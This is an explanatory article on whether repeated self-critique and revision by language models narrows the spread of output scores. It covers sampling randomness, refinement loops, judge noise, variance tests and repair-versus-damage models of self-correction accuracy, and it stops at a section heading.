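# Does Repeated Revision Narrow the Spread of Model Outputs, and Does a Narrower Spread Mean Better Outputs?

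## How model outputs are sampled, revised and scored

A language model usually generates a different text each time it is given the same prompt. Suppose someone asks a model twenty times for a 300-word explanation of why the sea is salty, and a reader scores each draft from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Two drafts get a 1, four get a 2, eight get a 3, four get a 4 and two get a 5. The model then criticises and revises each draft three times, and the reader scores the final versions. Eleven get a 3 and nine get a 4.

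A refinement loop is a common procedure that feeds an output back to a model for critique and revision. Each pass is called a round. Score spread is how far apart the scores of several outputs to the same prompt are. Outputs can also vary in wording and meaning, which score spread does not measure. A contraction is a fall in score spread from one round to the next.

Comparing the spread of scores before and after revision shows whether it shrank, but not whether the outputs improved. Scores can cluster around a mediocre level as easily as a high one, and a reader who rewards smooth prose may miss a false statement about where the salt comes from. In the example, the bad drafts disappeared from the twenty revised texts, but the average score rose by less than half a point and the two best drafts scored lower after revision.

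### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

Language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to them. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) gives the usual formula for this step, in which $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature:

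$$P_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Take a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The temperature changes their chances as follows (rounded):

| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

At a temperature of $T = 1$, the model uses the probabilities it learned in training without adjustment (*Reliability Under Randomness*, 2026). Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be picked. Lowering it shifts probability towards the most likely token, which has nearly all of it as $T$ approaches 0. Always picking the most likely token is called greedy decoding. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, exclude the least likely tokens before one is sampled.

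Each token then becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so one different token early on can change the rest of the output. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, where theory predicts identical outputs. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

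Rounding caused the differences. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order of the additions. When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant routines with ones that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out the same. Rounding matters more for reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how small early differences cascade into different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

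Users of some recent models can no longer set the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* requires developers to leave out the temperature and both of the other settings. Two Google models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.6 Flash, still accept all three, but changing them has no effect, according to a blog post by the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide. Anyone repeating an older experiment on these models therefore can't use temperature to control how much first drafts vary, and has to measure that variation instead.

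### The steps of a refinement loop

The loop that later studies most often take as their starting point comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model does all the work, with no extra training. It needs three prompts: one for drafting ($p_{gen}$), one for feedback ($p_{fb}$) and one for revising ($p_{refine}$). Each contains a few worked examples of its step. Writing $x$ for the task, $M$ for the model and $\|$ for joining texts end to end, the procedure runs:

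1. Generate a first draft, $y_0 = M(p_{gen} \| x)$.
2. Generate feedback on the current draft, $fb_t = M(p_{fb} \| x \| y_t)$.
3. Check the stopping rule. If it holds, return $y_t$.
4. Otherwise generate a revision from the task and the whole history of drafts and feedback, $y_{t+1} = M(p_{refine} \| x \| y_0 \| fb_0 \| \dots \| y_t \| fb_t)$, and go back to step 2.

Madaan and colleagues wanted feedback to name a particular fault and propose a concrete remedy. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ in a loop. The feedback identifies the loop as the slow part and suggests the formula $n(n+1)/2$, which the revised program uses. In another, someone mentions an interest in table tennis, and the draft reply is friendly but empty. The feedback scores the reply out of 3 on each of ten aspects, for a total of 20 out of 30. It gets full marks for relevance, consistency, safety and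 fluency, but only 1 each for being informative, interesting, helpful and specific. The revised reply suggests beginner tutorials on YouTube.

The formulas don't show all of the randomness in the revision loop. Feedback and revisions are model outputs too, and Madaan and colleagues generated them at a temperature of 0.7 in their main experiments (they call this greedy decoding, which strictly means temperature 0). Two runs from the same first draft can therefore diverge in the first round.

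Revision methods also differ in how much the model sees. Self-Refine gives it the full history. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) gave the model only its own previous output and a short instruction, leaving out the original task. Some instructions were vague, such as a request to improve the text. Others were more specific, asking for more novel or more practical output, or for faster or more readable code.

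Stopping rules affect how scores compare across rounds. Self-Refine stops either after a fixed number of rounds or when the feedback contains a signal that the draft is good enough, with a maximum of four rounds in most of its tasks. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that when the model's own judgement ends the loop, the model frequently accepts the first draft, so most questions get no revision. A table of scores after round three would then consist mostly of unrevised first drafts. One variant in *ATLAS* prevents this by requiring at least three drafts and a more sceptical review. Javaji and colleagues ran every conversation for twelve turns, the first of which was the draft.

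Other rules watch the text or the budget. A user can stop once successive versions barely differ, judged by edit distance (roughly, the number of changes that turn one version into the next) and by whether the length has settled, as *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) suggests. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, treat the matter as a decision about cost. Let $g(x)$ be the payoff from accepting an output with score $x$, let $c$ be the price of another round, and let $V_{k+1}$ be the value of the best policy from the next round on. Their rule is to stop at round $k$ when

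$$g(x) \geq -c + E[V_{k+1}(x_{k+1})]$$

that is, when the output in hand is worth at least as much as the expected result of carrying on, minus the cost. For Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three models they used, a round cost about one cent.

Studies differ in which version they keep. The basic Self-Refine procedure returns the last one, but for dialogue, Madaan and colleagues returned the revision with the highest total score from the feedback step, excluding the first draft. Hammar and colleagues keep the best program found so far, so the score they track cannot fall even if a revision is worse. Any spread that a study reports after several rounds therefore reflects how it chose which versions to keep, as well as the revising itself.

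### Where the feedback comes from

In Self-Refine, the same model writes the draft and critiques it, so if it misreads a problem once, it may misread it again. Feedback can also come from outside the model, and people, compilers and trained reward functions had all served as critics before 2023. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) contrasts Self-Refine with CRITIC, which bases its critiques on the results of external tools. The paper itself studies revision with complete and exact reports from a verifier, a check that does not rely on opinion. The loop of Hammar and colleagues also uses such a check. It runs each new program against a suite of tests and assigns 0 if the tests fail. Otherwise, it assigns a score between 0 and 1 that is higher for programs that use less time and memory. The model then gets the current score as feedback.

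Revision methods also differ in how much the feedback reveals. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,000 problems with checklists, distinguishes self-refinement, in which the model gets no hint about what is wrong, from guided refinement, in which it gets the checklist items that its previous answer failed. An intermediate setting discloses only some of the items. Because guided refinement gives the model part of what a good output would contain, its scores measure a different ability from self-refinement scores.

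Commercial products now include such loops. In Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a user describes a task for an AI agent and supplies a rubric, a written list of criteria. A separate grader, which does not see the agent's working, marks each criterion and explains what failed. The agent revises until the grader passes the work or the rounds run out (three by default, twenty at most). The grader can also use tools. In Anthropic's worked example, *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), it fetches every web address in a research brief and checks every quotation. This establishes as fact whether a quotation appears on a page, but whether the brief covers its topic well enough is still the grader's opinion.

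### Judges and verifiers

A judge is a model or person that scores outputs by opinion, usually with a rubric. Most judges score several quality dimensions separately, such as clarity, originality or helpfulness, because a text can do well on one and badly on another. The ten aspects in the table tennis example are quality dimensions. Lee and colleagues break the judgement down further by having GPT-4.1 answer yes-or-no questions about each output, with an average of about ten questions per problem.

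Anthropic advises users to write specific scoring criteria, such as that a data file has a column of prices given as numbers. A criterion that only asks for good-looking data is too vague, and vague criteria make evaluations noisy. A judge may even give the same text different scores on two occasions. This variation, called judge noise, adds to the spread of scores without any difference in the outputs.

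Verifiers include unit tests (small programs that check whether code returns the right result), answer keys and proof checkers. Confident prose does not raise the score an output gets from a verifier, but verifiers have limits. For example, a test suite covers only the cases that somebody thought to include.

Javaji and colleagues used both kinds of scoring in one study. For programming problems, they ran each version of the code against unit tests, which it either passed or failed, and separately had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate its readability. Research ideas have no answer key, so they used only Gemini's ratings of qualities such as novelty and feasibility. For mathematics, a Gemini model compared each final answer with the known solution, which still required it to judge whether two expressions meant the same thing. The same model also rated the soundness of the reasoning from 1 to 10.

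An output's quality rating may not match the result of a correctness check. For example, a program can be pleasant to read but fail its tests. A study that reports only ratings therefore doesn't show whether revision makes answers correct more often.

Some studies compare outputs in pairs instead of rating or checking each text. For several of their tasks, Madaan and colleagues showed people two outputs, one with refinement and one without, and asked which was better. Such comparisons yield a preference rate but no score for each output, so they can't be used to calculate a spread of scores.

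### Mean, variance and standard deviation

If five first drafts score 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4, their mean is 15 / 5 = 3. The scores differ from the mean by −2, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The squares of these differences are 4, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the variance is their average, 6 / 5 = 1.2. Squaring keeps negative and positive differences from cancelling, and it makes one distant score count for more than several near ones. Here the score of 1 contributes 4 of the 6 in the sum of squares. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 1.10, and unlike the variance it is in the same units as the scores.

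In symbols, for $n$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with mean $\bar{s}$, the variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar{s})^2$$

To estimate the variance of all the drafts the model might have produced, researchers treat the drafts as a sample and divide by $n - 1$ instead. For the five scores, that gives 6 / 4 = 1.5. With so few drafts, the difference is large enough to confuse comparisons between studies.

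The twenty explanations of why the sea is salty had a mean score of 3 and a variance of 1.2 before revision. After three rounds, the mean was 3.45 and the variance about 0.25, so the standard deviation fell from about 1.10 to 0.50. But variance does not measure how high the scores are. The scores 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 have the same variance, 0.24, as the scores 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5.

The variance of a verifier's results can fall when outputs improve or when they get worse. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the mean is the share of outputs that pass, $p$, and the variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when half the outputs pass. If ten of twenty programs pass before revision, the variance falls to 0 whether revision fixes the ten that failed or breaks the ten that worked.

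## Which spread is being measured

Researchers who work on repeated generation and revision use the word "variance" for at least five quantities. Take the twenty explanations of why the sea is salty, each revised over three rounds:

| Quantity | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Score spread | Prompt and round | The output: twenty explanations get twenty scores |
| Spread across prompts | Model and procedure | The prompt: an explanation of tides scores higher than one of inflation |
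| Judge noise | Output | The scoring occasion: one explanation gets a 3, then a 4 |
| Change between drafts | First draft | The round: version 3 differs from version 2 in score or text |
| Difference in wording | Prompt and round | The text: two explanations share few words |

One of these can fall while another does not. Suppose one explanation stops changing after the second round with a score of 2, and another stops with a 5. The change between drafts is then zero, but their scores still differ by three points. Wording and scores can also vary independently. Twenty texts may all get a 3 with hardly a sentence in common. If they instead share an outline and stock phrases, they may still differ in whether they name the right source of the salt.

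Differences between prompts can account for most of the spread in scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), 74% of the variance in a judge's scores lay between prompts and only 26% between candidate answers to the same prompt. With those proportions, halving the variance within every prompt would reduce the variance of the pooled scores by only 13%. A study of contraction therefore has to calculate the spread for each prompt separately.

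Verifier results can show the same pattern. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so most problems had no spread between runs. Results differed greatly between problems, however. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and caution that their figures apply only to that setting.

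An average over many tasks may look stable even when the individual results are not. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) ran one coding agent through the same 32 test sessions five times. Its overall score had a standard deviation (SD) of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but in 16 sessions the agent passed the formal checks on some runs and failed them on others. These changes largely cancelled out in the overall score. The formal checks accounted for 60.5% of the remaining variance, so most of it came from the agent's work rather than the judge's ratings.

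### Separating quality from judge noise

A score depends on the output and on the occasion when the judge scored it. Let $q$ be the average score that an output would get if the judge scored it very many times, and let $e$ be the amount by which one particular score misses that average. The variance of the observed scores then has two parts:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} = \sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$$

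Here $\sigma^2_{\text{true}}$ is the variance of $q$ across outputs. The other term is the variance of $e$, averaged over outputs if some are harder to score consistently than others. "True" has a narrow meaning in this formula, because $q$ includes a judge's consistent biases, such as always overrating long texts.

Variances add up in this way but SDs do not, so the SDs have to be squared before subtracting. Suppose the observed SD falls from 1.0 to 0.7 after revision. What that means depends on the judge:

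| | Observed SD | Judge SD | True SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady judge noise, before | 1.0 | 0.60 | √(1.00 − 0.36) = 0.80 |
| Steady judge noise, after | 0.7 | 0.60 | √(0.49 − 0.36) = 0.36 |
| Falling judge noise, before | 1.0 | 0.90 | √(1.00 − 0.81) = 0.44 |
| Falling judge noise, after | 0.7 | 0.55 | √(0.49 − 0.30) = 0.43 |

If judge noise stayed the same, the true SD fell by more than half, so the observed fall of 30% understates the contraction. If judge noise fell, the outputs are about as uneven as before. Revision could reduce judge noise by removing ambiguous passages that the judge scores inconsistently, or by moving scores to the end of the scale, where they have less room to vary. To distinguish the two cases, researchers have to measure the noise on the revised texts as well as on the first drafts.

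To do this, they can have the judge score each of $R$ outputs $M$ times. The variance among the $M$ scores of one output, averaged over all the outputs, estimates the judge noise, $\hat{\sigma}^2$. The variance among the $R$ output means still contains some of that noise, so the estimate of the true variance subtracts it:

$$\hat{\tau}^2 = \text{variance of the output means} - \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2}{M}$$

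Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, applied this estimator to "agent evolution", a loop in which a model rewrites the prompts or other materials that an AI agent uses, and usually keeps versions that score higher. The noise came from the agent, whose performance varies between attempts at the same task, but the algebra is the same. The estimate is negative when the means differ less than noise alone would predict, which happened in 9 of 117 configurations. Zeng and colleagues reported these estimates as zero, but kept the negative values when comparing rounds, because replacing them with zeros would have inflated the small spreads of the early rounds.

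All eight runs of a method started from the same material, so the spread between runs began at zero, and it then grew. By the final round, the noise-corrected variance was between 4.2 and 24.5 squared percentage points, depending on the method and model, or an SD of roughly 2 to 5 points. These loops revised an agent's instructions, not its answers, so the result does not carry over directly to a procedure like Self-Refine. It does show that researchers can track a noise-corrected spread from round to round.

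A judge that gives the same text the same score every time can still be unreliable. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 55 versions of each of 60 group travel plans, changing the wording, order or formatting but not the content. At temperature 0, Gemini 3 Flash gave an unchanged plan the same score on all five repeats. Across the altered versions, the variance of its scores ranged from 0.12 to 1.72, depending on group size and plan quality. For comparison, the other two judges had variances of 0.15 to 1.77 on unchanged plans.

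Every round of a refinement loop rewrites the text, so some of the change in a score may come from the new presentation. If revision also gives all the texts a similar layout and phrasing, their scores could move closer together for that reason alone.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge gave 20 responses the same scores when it scored them again. This produced a perfect reliability coefficient of 1.000, but a bad judge that repeated its scores exactly would have got the same result. The study then varied the wording of the scoring instruction instead. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes generalizability theory, a general method for such designs that estimates separate variances for the responses, the wording of the instruction, the judge model and the repeated runs. The method also separates differences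 in strictness from differences in ranking. Judges that rank the outputs differently can produce different spreads from the same texts, while a judge that takes a point off every output leaves the spread unchanged.

### How large run variance and judge noise are

Some judges often give different verdicts on the same texts. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two answers, in random order, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on that pair. Judges may be more consistent when the answers differ more in quality. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Both judges are small, older models, and they ran at a temperature of 1. The decomposition needs judge noise expressed as an SD, which a rate of changed verdicts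 can't supply.

Scores can vary more between judges than between repeated runs of the same judge. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated scores from one judge had an average SD of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the metric. Three judges' scores for the same output had an SD of 0.100 to 0.221. Researchers who change judges between revision rounds could easily mistake the resulting difference in scores for an effect of revision.

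The spread between first drafts also depends on the model that writes them. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, more capable models had less variance between generations, but judges still differed substantially in strictness. With a strong model, revision may therefore have less spread to remove, and differences between judges may account for more of the spread that remains.

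Scores for whole benchmarks are much more repeatable than scores for single outputs. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge scored the same 9,045 answers from each of three models five times. No model's overall score varied by more than 0.0017, and 86% to 90% of the answers got the same score every time. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), rerunning an unchanged judge moved the overall score by only about a point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts.

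Averaging explains much of the difference. Taking the mean of $N$ independent scores divides the noise SD by $\sqrt{N}$, so a judge SD of 0.6 on one text becomes 0.06 on an average over 100 texts. A researcher who used the noise figure for a whole benchmark in the decomposition for single drafts would subtract far too little noise.

Two studies measured both sources of variation in overall benchmark scores. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) asked three AI products 120 questions about office documents. They collected three fresh sets of answers from each product, and a panel of three judge models graded every set three times. The standard deviation of overall accuracy was 0.25 to 0.45 percentage points across fresh sets of answers, and 0.15 to 0.18 points across repeated gradings. Zeng and colleagues found larger values for agents, with up to 4.5 points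 for evaluation noise and up to 12.3 points for true differences between runs. In both studies, scores could vary more between runs than between gradings of the same run.

### Testing whether the spread fell

The range, which is the highest score minus the lowest, tends to grow with the number of outputs because more samples give more chances of an extreme score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 2.3 standard deviations for 5 samples, 3.7 for 20 and 4.5 for 50. Someone who scored 20 first drafts but only 5 revisions would therefore expect a smaller range among the revisions even if revising had no effect.

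The SD does not have this problem to the same degree, but it is imprecise when the sample is small. Its standard error, the typical amount by which an estimate misses the real value, is roughly this fraction of the SD for normal scores:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}}$$

For normally distributed data, the standard error of an estimated standard deviation is about 35% of its value with 5 samples, 16% with 20 and 10% with 50. It is 50% with three samples, the number of answer sets Shaik and colleagues had for each product. If a starting standard deviation of 1.0 comes from five drafts, a fall to 0.7 is smaller than the standard error of that starting value.

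The traditional test for a difference in spread divides the larger variance by the smaller. For a fall in SD from 1.0 to 0.7, the ratio is 1.00 / 0.49, or 2.04. If scores are normally distributed and two independent groups have the same true spread, the ratio exceeds 9.6 by chance in 5% of cases with five drafts per group. That threshold is about 2.5 with twenty drafts per group and 1.8 with fifty, so a ratio of 2.04 would be statistically significant at the 5% level with fifty drafts per group but not with twenty.

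The variance ratio test can falsely indicate a difference in spread when scores are not normally distributed, and whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 often aren't. The Brown–Forsythe test is less prone to this error. It replaces each score with its distance from its group's median, then tests whether the average distance differs between groups.

The choice of test can change the conclusion. In the example of the twenty explanations, the variance fell from 1.2 to about 0.25, a ratio of almost 5. The traditional test gives a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a difference this large would be rare if the spread had not really changed. The average distance from the median fell less, from 0.80 to 0.45, and the Brown–Forsythe test, which compares these distances, gives a p-value of about 0.10.

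Neither test is quite right for this comparison, because both treat the first drafts and the revisions as unrelated groups. Each revision comes from a particular draft, and a draft that starts with a high score may well keep one. The Pitman–Morgan test takes this link into account. Let $X$ be a draft's score before revision and $Y$ its score afterwards. Across all the drafts,

$$\text{Cov}(X+Y,\; X-Y) = \text{Var}(X) - \text{Var}(Y)$$

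If the two variances are equal, the sums and differences are uncorrelated, so a correlation between them is evidence that the spread changed. With $F$ for the variance ratio and $r$ for the correlation between scores before and after, the test statistic is

$$t = \frac{(F-1)\sqrt{n-2}}{2\sqrt{F(1-r^2)}}$$

If the SD of twenty drafts' scores falls from 1.0 to 0.7 and the scores before and after revision are uncorrelated, the Pitman–Morgan test gives a $t$ of 1.55 and a p-value of about 0.14. If the correlation is 0.8, $t$ rises to 2.58 and the p-value drops to about 0.02. An unpaired test would miss this extra evidence. The Pitman–Morgan test assumes roughly normal scores, so a permutation test is a useful check when ratings are coarse. It subtracts each group's mean from its scores, repeatedly swaps the before and after scores of randomly chosen drafts, and counts how often the swaps produce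 a difference in spread at least as large as the real one.

Pass-or-fail results need a different paired test, because their variance depends entirely on the pass rate. McNemar's test compares the number of outputs that went from fail to pass with the number that went from pass to fail. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) used it in a study of AI code review. Kwon planted defects in eight programs and ran each review procedure three times on every program, for 24 runs per procedure. A second review pass raised the number of runs that found the planted defect from 15 to 18 with one procedure and from 20 to 22 with another. The second pass lost no defect that the first had found, but the p-values were 0.25 and 0.50, and all five gains came from the same program.

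Several runs on one program are not independent evidence, and neither are several drafts written for one prompt. When Kwon treated all 24 runs as independent, one comparison between procedures had a p-value of 0.017. A test that kept the runs on each program together gave 0.0625. Zhou and colleagues found that ignoring this kind of grouping made their confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems. In a study of revision, it is safer to calculate the change in spread for each prompt and treat each prompt as one observation, which makes the number of prompts important. If the spread fell for seven of eight prompts and rose for the other, a sign test would give a p-value of 0.07.

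Kwon's results also do not show whether the spread narrowed. The two procedures had identical prompts in the first round but found the defect in 15 and 20 runs. After the second pass, the totals were 18 and 22, so the gap had shrunk from five to four. Kwon declined to claim that the pipeline had reduced variance, because the study had not measured dispersion, and proposed a next experiment that would repeat the same design many times with dispersion as the main outcome. Kwon describes the first-round gap as run-to-run variance, but it is a single difference between two totals, and Kwon had not verified that the model versions and settings were the same.

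## How repeated revision can narrow or widen a spread

Suppose revision moves every score halfway towards 70. A draft at 40 gains 15 points, a draft at 90 loses 10, and the gap between them falls from 50 points to 25. If the scores moved halfway towards 50 instead, the gap would also fall to 25, but the weaker draft would gain only 5 points and the better one would lose 20. How much the gap narrows depends on how far each score moves towards the target, while the effect on quality also depends on what the target is.

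### A model for graded scores

Let $x_t$ be a draft's score after round $t$. Let $m$ be the target level, the score towards which the refinement loop pulls outputs, and let $b$ be the fraction of the distance to $m$ that remains after one round. Then

$$x_{t+1} = m + b(x_t - m) + e_t$$

The term $e_t$ is random, with a mean of zero and an SD of $s$. It stands for everything that makes two revisions of the same draft differ in quality, such as whether the feedback happens to include a good suggestion. We assume that $e_t$ does not depend on the old score.

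Over many drafts the random terms cancel out, so the mean $\mu$ simply moves towards the target:

$$\mu_{t+1} = m + b(\mu_t - m)$$

The variance $v$ behaves differently. Adding the same number to every score leaves the distances between them unchanged, so $m$ drops out. Multiplying every score by $b$ multiplies the variance by $b^2$, and the random term adds $s^2$:

$$v_{t+1} = b^2 v_t + s^2$$

If $b$ is between −1 and 1, the variance approaches a level at which each round adds as much variance as it removes. Setting $v_{t+1} = v_t$ gives this level as $v = s^2/(1-b^2)$.

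With $b = 0.5$ and $s = 3$, a group of drafts with a mean of 60 and an SD of 10 has a variance of 0.25 × 100 + 9 = 34 after one round, so the SD falls to 5.8. The table shows this group over three rounds with two different targets. The last column uses a starting SD of 2 instead.

| Round | SD, starting from 10 | Mean if $m = 70$ | Mean if $m = 50$ | SD, starting from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 2 |
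| 1 | 5.8 | 65 | 55 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 68.75 | 51.25 | 3.4 |

The spread changes in the same way whether the target is 70 or 50, so the SDs alone don't show whether a loop raised or lowered the mean by almost 9 points.

With these values the SD settles at about 3.5. Revision narrows the spread if the drafts start with a larger SD and widens it if they start with a smaller one, because rewriting then adds more variation than the pull removes. Revision may often widen the spread for strong models, since their first drafts tend to vary less, as *CyclicJudge* reported.

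If $b = 0$, the revision doesn't depend on the old draft, and the SD drops to 3 in a single round. If $b = 1$, there is no pull toward a common value, so each round adds 9 to the variance and the SD rises from 10 to 11.3 after three rounds. If $b$ is above 1, revision magnifies the differences between drafts, which could happen if a model greatly improves clear drafts but can't fix confused ones. At $b = 1.2$ the SD would reach 18 after three rounds, although a bounded scale would soon stop the growth.

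The model also assumes one target for all the drafts, which may be wrong even for a single prompt. Suppose half the drafts follow an outline that revision can bring to 60, and half follow one that it can bring to 80. Revision narrows each half around its own target, but the two targets have an SD of 10. The overall SD settles at √(100 + 12), or 10.6, however many rounds follow.

To estimate $b$ and $m$, researchers can plot each revised score against the old one and fit a straight line. The slope is $b$, and the line crosses the diagonal, where old and new scores are equal, at $m$. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, fitted a similar line to chains of 50 rewrites, in which each copy of a model saw only the previous copy's text. They started from 20 human texts and measured toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each property, they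 predicted the final value from the initial one and took one minus the slope as the strength of the pull. The pull was stronger for open-ended instructions than for constrained ones. Their slope covers the whole chain, so it corresponds to $b^{50}$, and even a weak pull per rewrite, with $b = 0.95$, would give a slope of only about 0.08.

A slope below 1 can also come from judge noise. Suppose nobody revises anything and a judge scores the same texts twice. If the texts' true quality has an SD of 8 and the judge's error has an SD of 6, the observed SD is 10 both times, and the slope of the second scores on the first is 64/100, or 0.64. In a group with a mean of 60, a text that first got 40 would get about 47 on average the second time, because judge error accounts for part of its low first score. This effect, called regression toward the mean, makes the worst drafts seem to improve and the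 best seem to decline even though the spread doesn't change.

Later rounds can help separate the two explanations. If a real pull had produced the slope of 0.64, the slope of the round-three scores on the first-draft scores would be 0.64³, or about 0.26. If the texts had not changed, it would still be 0.64.

### A model for right and wrong answers

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, follows an equation of the same form. Let $r$ be the repair rate and $d$ the damage rate. After a round, the right answers are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

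$$Acc_t = (1-d)\,Acc_{t-1} + r\,(1 - Acc_{t-1})$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this with different labels. Their "confidence level", $CL$, is the chance that a right answer stays right, so $CL = 1 - d$. Their "critique score", $CS$, is the repair rate $r$. Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which happens at

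$$Upp = \frac{CS}{1 - CL + CS} = \frac{r}{r+d}$$

Subtracting $Upp$ from both sides of the first equation shows that each round multiplies the distance to this limit by $\alpha = CL - CS = 1 - d - r$. After $t$ rounds,

$$Acc_t = Upp - \alpha^t\,(Upp - Acc_0)$$

This matches the equation for the mean in the linear model, with $Upp$ as the target level and $\alpha$ in place of $b$. With a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 10%, the limit is 75% and $\alpha$ is 0.6. Over three rounds, an accuracy of 50% rises to 60%, 66% and 70%, while an accuracy of 90% falls to 84%, 80% and 78%. Yang and colleagues call the limit an upper bound, but it is a lower bound for a model that starts above it.

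A model can therefore be good at repairing its mistakes and still lose accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted repairs and damage for 29 open-weight models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and damaged 19% of its right ones. It started far below the limit of about 65% given by the formula, and its accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B also repaired 35% of its wrong answers and damaged only 5% of its right ones. But it started slightly above its limit of about 87%, and its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2%.

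Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, states the same condition as a ratio. To break even, the repair rate must be three times the damage rate at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%, because a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right answers that revision can damage.

Yang and colleagues tested the formula by estimating the rates from a single round and comparing the predicted curve with the actual results over five rounds. In each round, the model saw the question and its own previous answer, and the prompt only asked the question again. They plotted the curves for eight models and eight datasets, though not for every combination, and reported a close fit.

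They also varied Llama3-8B-Instruct's starting accuracy. For multiple-choice questions, they set the probability of the right option directly and split the rest evenly among the wrong ones. For open-ended questions, they sampled many answers and chose enough right ones to reach the accuracy they wanted. If the model had never produced a right answer, they took one from the dataset, and if it had never produced a wrong one, they made one by cutting a right answer short. The model reached the same final accuracy from starting accuracies of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%.

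The run that started at 100% accuracy shows that convergence can make outputs worse. Revision lowered its accuracy to the same level that the run starting with only wrong answers rose to. That level depended on how often the loop corrected wrong answers relative to how often it spoiled right ones. A loop with a worse balance would have produced the same agreement at a lower accuracy.

A prompt can be enough to make revision damage more right answers than it repairs wrong ones. When Yang and colleagues used "Are you sure?" with the same model on GSM8K, the question led the model to abandon right answers, and accuracy fell round by round towards a limit. Zhang compared five revision instructions on BoolQ, applying each to the same first answers from 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral wording lowered it least. Wordings that pressed models harder to switch answers increased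 damage more than repair.

Two other groups use the same model under different names. In *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use the terms improvement and degradation. They had an 8-billion-parameter model check and revise its answers to competition problems for up to 80 rounds. Average accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 problems. They say convergence to a correct solution is guaranteed if improvement is even slightly more likely than degradation, but this guarantee depends on running many chains and taking a majority vote. With an improvement rate of 6% and a degradation rate of 5%, a single chain would end up right only 55% of the time.

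*MarkovScale* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the limit to decide whether to revise at all. For each question, small neural networks predict the chance that the first answer is right and the chances of repair and damage. If the first answer's predicted chance of being right is at least the limit plus a margin for error, the system does not revise it.

### Checking the formula on Self-Refine

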